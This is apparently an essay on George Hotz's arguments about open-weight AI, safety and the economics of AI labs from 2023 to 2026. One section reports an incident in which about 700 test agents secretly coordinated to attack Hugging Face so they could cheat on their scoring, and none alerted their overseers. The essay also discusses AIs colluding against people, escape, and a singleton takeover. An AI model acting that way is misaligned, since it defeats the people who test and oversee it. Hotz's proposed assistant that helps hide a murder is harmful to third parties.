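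They ended up arguing about the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the one-shot version, the players never meet again, so neither can punish the other later.

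Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not get out of this trap. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown that certain simple programs can escape it if each reads the other's source code and proves that the other will cooperate. Hotz replied that nobody could prove such a thing about practical AIs, which he expected to remain inscrutable masses of weights. He added that his source code was the last thing he would hand over in a negotiation.

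He is probably right about the proofs. An AI would also need to know that the code it had read was the code the other AI was running. But the one-shot game is an unusually hard case. AIs that deal with each other repeatedly could build up reputations and refuse to work with cheats, much as companies form cartels and states form alliances without reading each other's minds. Hotz had told Leahy that people team up mainly to scam somebody else. He meant this as proof that humanity isn't aligned with itself, but AIs might unite against people for the same reason.

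Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated, asked why endless fighting among the AIs would save anyone. Hotz thought the AIs would go after easier material first, such as Jupiter, because people would fight back. If the AIs eventually returned for the Earth, he thought, it would happen slowly and be a problem for later generations.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents did coordinate without anyone asking them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the AI evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, and each was meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, mainly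 to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others divided the work further. Some risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the group. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

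This counts against Hotz's confidence that AIs would get in each other's way. The agents were the inscrutable kind he had in mind, and they cooperated by sending messages and agreeing on rules, without proving anything about each other's code. Their situation wasn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, though, because they mostly had the same goal. Some of the sacrifices were also small, because agents that had already seen forbidden answers expected to fail anyway. Axios quotes one as reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

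The agents were also all OpenAI's. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that the main model in the attack was an internal one and that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Hotz was talking about AIs with different owners and goals, which would have reasons to stop each other, and the incident didn't test that. He could even cite the incident as support, since one company running tens of thousands of agents on its own models is the kind of concentration he warns about.

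But publishing weights doesn't automatically produce the variety he is counting on. If a million people download the best open model, they have a million copies of the same AI. They could retrain their copies and give them rival goals, but many people will run the model unchanged.

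## Late 2023 to 2026: Hotz beside Yann LeCun and other advocates of open weights

By the autumn of 2023, governments were considering whether to let companies keep publishing their strongest models. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and directed the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing weights. Hotz had told Leahy he would start to worry only at a vastly larger scale. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, all living people together perform 10²⁶ calculations in less than a second.

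A day later Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an open letter on AI safety and openness. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty rules could concentrate power. They included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks.

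In March 2024 the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued over open-source AI. According to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024), Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, praised the company online after Musk sued it partly for giving up on open source. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source research. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought America was in a technological and economic war with China that it had to win.

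Andreessen took the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. A real Manhattan Project would have vetted its staff, watched them constantly and posted armed guards. He assumed that Chinese spies had instead got into every American AI laboratory and were downloading its research nightly. They could bribe the cleaners to plug in USB sticks. He then called the exercise absurd, because AI is mathematics and not a bomb, but it provides a good argument against secrecy. If a laboratory can't keep its weights from a foreign state, closing them mainly keeps them from the public. Khosla could still reply that having the weights stolen once is better than letting a million people download them, and he agreed that the laboratories needed far better security.

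LeCun joined in, saying that nobody was asking to ban closed models, while some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open ones. He said some of them cited military and economic security and others "the fantasy of existential risk".

California's legislature then passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. Developers can't shut down copies of published weights that other people run, so legislators had amended the bill to limit the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. LeCun still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

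Hotz's known contributions in these years were podcasts, debates and products, consistent with his preference for hardware over legal protection. But SB 1047 failed after companies, researchers and members of Congress objected to it, so in this case political opposition did more for open weights than the tinybox had.

### Hotz and LeCun

LeCun and Hotz both fear that a small number of companies will control AI. In October 2023 LeCun warned Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, that this would happen if campaigns about the risk of human extinction succeeded. But LeCun thought the campaigners were wrong about the danger, whereas Hotz accepts that the danger is real and gives it as his reason for supporting openness.

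LeCun has often said that language models understand less about the physical world than a house cat does. He expects much smarter machines eventually, but from a different design, which he set out in a 2022 paper and calls objective-driven AI. Such a machine would contain a model of the world that predicts what each possible course of action would lead to. It would then search for the actions, a, that give the lowest total cost. In outline, it minimises

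T(a) + G(a)

where T measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task and G is a heavy penalty for predicted harm. A household robot built this way would go the long way round if it predicted that the short way would knock someone over. The designers fix G in advance, and the machine can't trade it away by being clever about T.

This depends on the machine predicting harm correctly and on the designers having anticipated it. It also fits badly with open weights, because anyone who has the whole system on their own computer can set G to zero. LeCun answers the concern about malicious users much as Hotz does, by arguing that well-meaning people will have AI too, and more of it. His safe design therefore protects people from accidents, but he relies on the balance of power as much as Hotz does to protect them from deliberate misuse.

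Hotz would set G to zero. AI 2040 proposes a consortium to oversee AI, which Hotz called world government in a July 2026 essay. He compared it to Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of private gold, with graphics cards in place of gold. His alternative was "Plan L, for local", in which your AI would run in your home, work only for you and never refuse a request. It would find the cheapest hotel without a commission from a booking site, break into your Kindle to remove the advertisements, print your CV without the app that tries to sell you ink, and help you hide the body if you had killed your wife. Hotz tried that last request on ChatGPT, found it not very helpful, and counted this as a failed alignment test.

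The hotel and the printer are good examples because the company is using software against a customer who has nothing comparable. The murder is a bad example because giving everyone an AI doesn't help a woman who is already dead, and a definition of alignment that mentions only the owner leaves out her interests. Hotz accepts such harm for the sake of freedom, as many Americans do with guns. His practical reason for keeping the AI at home is that no company would want the legal trouble of serving such a model.

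Plan L is also hard to reconcile with his promise to Leahy to treat a powerful AI as an equal and let it go free. Now he wanted one that he could kick, and that would be sold for scrap at a police auction if he went to prison. That threat might work on a machine that cares about being scrapped, but such a machine would also have a reason to escape from the basement.

LeCun's case for openness is easier to accept because he asks nobody to tolerate a serious risk, but it depends on a forecast. Language models have since become strong programmers and, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, capable hackers, though they still lack some understanding of the physical world. Each such advance weakens the reassurance he gave in 2023. These advances weaken Hotz's argument less, because the more AI can do, the more it matters who has it, though a mistake about the balance of power would also do more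 harm.

LeCun worked for Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that releasing models did not undercut the company's revenue because its business did not depend on selling access to them. Hotz welcomed Meta's LLaMA but did not think the company was aligned with its users.

Meta's later record supports his caution. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and LeCun left around the end of that year to start his own company, AMI Labs, and pursue world models. In August 2026 Meta released a new model for developers and Zuckerberg published a manifesto in favour of open source, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). A developer who relied on Meta would have had to adapt to these changes in policy, but could have kept using any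 weights already downloaded.

### Who keeps the money

In 2025 Hotz added an economic argument to the political one. He argued that AI would create a great deal of value but that the companies building it would not capture that value. He published the first version of this argument on his blog in February, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model and frightened American investors.

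Some invented prices show how both could be true. Suppose an AI does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $2 to run. If only one company can do it, that company might charge $60. If ten companies have models that are about as good, competition pushes the price towards $2. The customer keeps nearly all the value, and none of the ten earns back what it spent on training. Open weights make this much more likely, because anyone with the hardware can sell the same service without training a model.

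In June 2026, in a post called *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, Hotz argued that investors still paid so much for the laboratories because a company whose product might end the world, or take everyone's job, can ask for almost any price. Three weeks later he extended this argument to the whole debate over openness, writing that the real motive behind the arguments about safety and China was "a fear of commodification". He thought that AI was arriving mostly because computers keep improving, and that the laboratories had a strong incentive to stop people from finding this out.

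Within a week, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that reportedly matched the best American ones on benchmarks. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, responded that the open approach makes AI "ungovernable". Hotz would predict this complaint from someone whose employer sells closed models. But Ball also said that he might be fine with publishing a model that posed this much risk, and that copying from other models could not explain how good Kimi was. Someone who only wanted to protect OpenAI's prices would be unlikely to say either of these things.

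Advocates of open models have commercial motives too. That same month Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joined X to argue that open models improve security and help countries to run their own AI. *Nvidia's CEO Wants to Support Open AI Models So Bad* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he shared a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging policymakers not to restrict them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and free models give more people a reason to buy chips. The tiny corp is in the same position on a far smaller scale. Huang did write that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier, which Hotz would not accept. But if a financial interest discredits Ball's arguments, it also discredits Hotz's, and both still have to be judged on their merits.

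### How far behind open models are

His forecast about profits is easier to check, because it depends on how quickly open models catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, reports that the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news feed, reports a similar finding from Hugging Face, that open models were two to five months behind and cost a tenth as much. A million output tokens (fragments of text) cost $4.40 from the open GLM-5.2 and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The discount seems to shrink as an open model gets closer to the frontier.

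Mozilla also compared the length of task that open and closed models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which put open models about 4.4 months behind. The length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. But in November METR reported that its latest measurements showed a doubling about every 3.6 months, so the gap may no longer be shrinking.

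Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of the other open models. American companies are putting Hotz's argument into practice. The Record reported in November that the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees had found Airbnb, DoorDash and others adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The two chairs consider this a security risk, so they had no reason to exaggerate the models' merits.

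The same evidence shows how few suppliers there are. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Users can run and adapt these models but cannot rebuild them, so they need somebody to keep publishing new ones. Most of the strongest come from a handful of Chinese companies, and Ball was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed them to publish. Hotz had hoped for fifty competing suppliers of compute, but the Chinese government might have to pressure only three or four companies to cut off open weights near the frontier.

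Investors have not accepted his account of the profits. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the day the blogger Zvi published *AI #195* (2026), and the Associated Press put the company's value at the close at roughly $1.75 trillion. That valuation is a bet on future profits and doesn't show that Anthropic will make them, and Hotz had already called the bet foolish. The prices Anthropic charges for its models are better evidence against him. It charged eleven times the price of GLM-5.2 for Fable 5 and still found customers, who evidently did not regard the two as the same commodity. A four-month lead can be worth a lot of money if a company keeps renewing it.

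His claim that doom is a sales pitch is harder to apply to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many such employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Hotz could answer that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies if it also held back the open models competing with theirs, and there is a real danger that a government might carry out the idea that way. But this is a far-fetched explanation of why so many employees signed, and a simpler one is that they were worried.

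### Hotz's change of mind in November 2026

By November, Hotz had more or less stopped saying that the fear was fake. In *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026), he accused Anthropic of pursuing a "singleton", a single power that nobody could oppose, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Agents would then work for other agents, and the company would no longer need suppliers, customers or anyone else. "And it may win," he added. He wrote that he had grown up on the same online writing about AI risk as Anthropic's founders, and had not believed in doom because he thought nobody capable would be stupid enough to bring it about.

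The accusation here is that Anthropic believes its own story, which is nearly the opposite of accusing it of using the story to sell shares. It also reveals a gap in the economic argument. Commodification protects people only as long as the laboratories need customers, who can go elsewhere. A company whose agents supplied one another would not need to match a rival that sold tokens for a tenth of the price.

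Hotz did not expect Anthropic's people to stay in charge either, since by the same logic the machines would not need them. He expected the attempt to cause a third world war, because the takeoff would be too slow to prevent one and many countries would refuse to submit. He thought China and its allies would win a war lasting more than a year by outproducing their opponents. In support, he asked whether the reader had ever played a real-time strategy game. He even called the war the good outcome, compared with a machine powerful enough to end all violence. Few people who worry about concentrated power would go that far, and a world war would give governments an excuse to seize the chips he wants people to own.

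He was less angry on 30 November, when he published *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra often wrote better small blocks of code than he did. He gave several models the first week's assignment from a programming course, and only Astra passed all the hidden tests, with code a third as long as that of Kimi, Claude Opus or GLM. Google's Gemini Neon beat him at writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. He had always imagined that tinygrad would one day search for the best kernels by itself, and he now concluded that this search "was just an LLM", a large language model. Earlier that year he had expected progress to level off, which he now called "dumb" in retrospect.

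He said all this made him take AI safety more seriously and fear self-improvement and a singleton even more. His reason was that a huge amount of existing software is badly inefficient, so a machine that could write far better code might get much more out of the chips already in place. He called this a powder keg. This argument undercuts the doubt he had expressed to Leahy about a millionfold advantage. He still thought it unlikely that anyone would gain a decisive advantage, but he no longer put the chance at zero. A four-month lag between closed and open models matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if the first laboratory to reach such a machine used those months to improve it.

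His view of a pause had softened as well. He said he would now support one if it could happen by magic, and objected only that in practice it would centralise power. He would rather take his chances with nature, which he called unforgiving, than with rulers he called psychopaths. He was fairly relaxed about cyberattacks and thought that even disruption on the scale of COVID might be "a bit of a vacation", though it would be harder on people who depend on a hospital's computers.

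Hotz still wanted to own an AI. He was running Kimi K3.1 in tinygrad on his own machines, and if all went well he expected to have a local model clearly smarter than himself within a year or two. He thanked Moonshot, Z.ai, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek for keeping their models open, and suspected that people like DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would be the heroes of the era. But he had used Claude Fable 5.2, which directed a team of other Claude models, to build a server on tinygrad that performed better than one he could have built himself in the same time. The models that had outdone him, Astra, Neon and Fable, were all closed.
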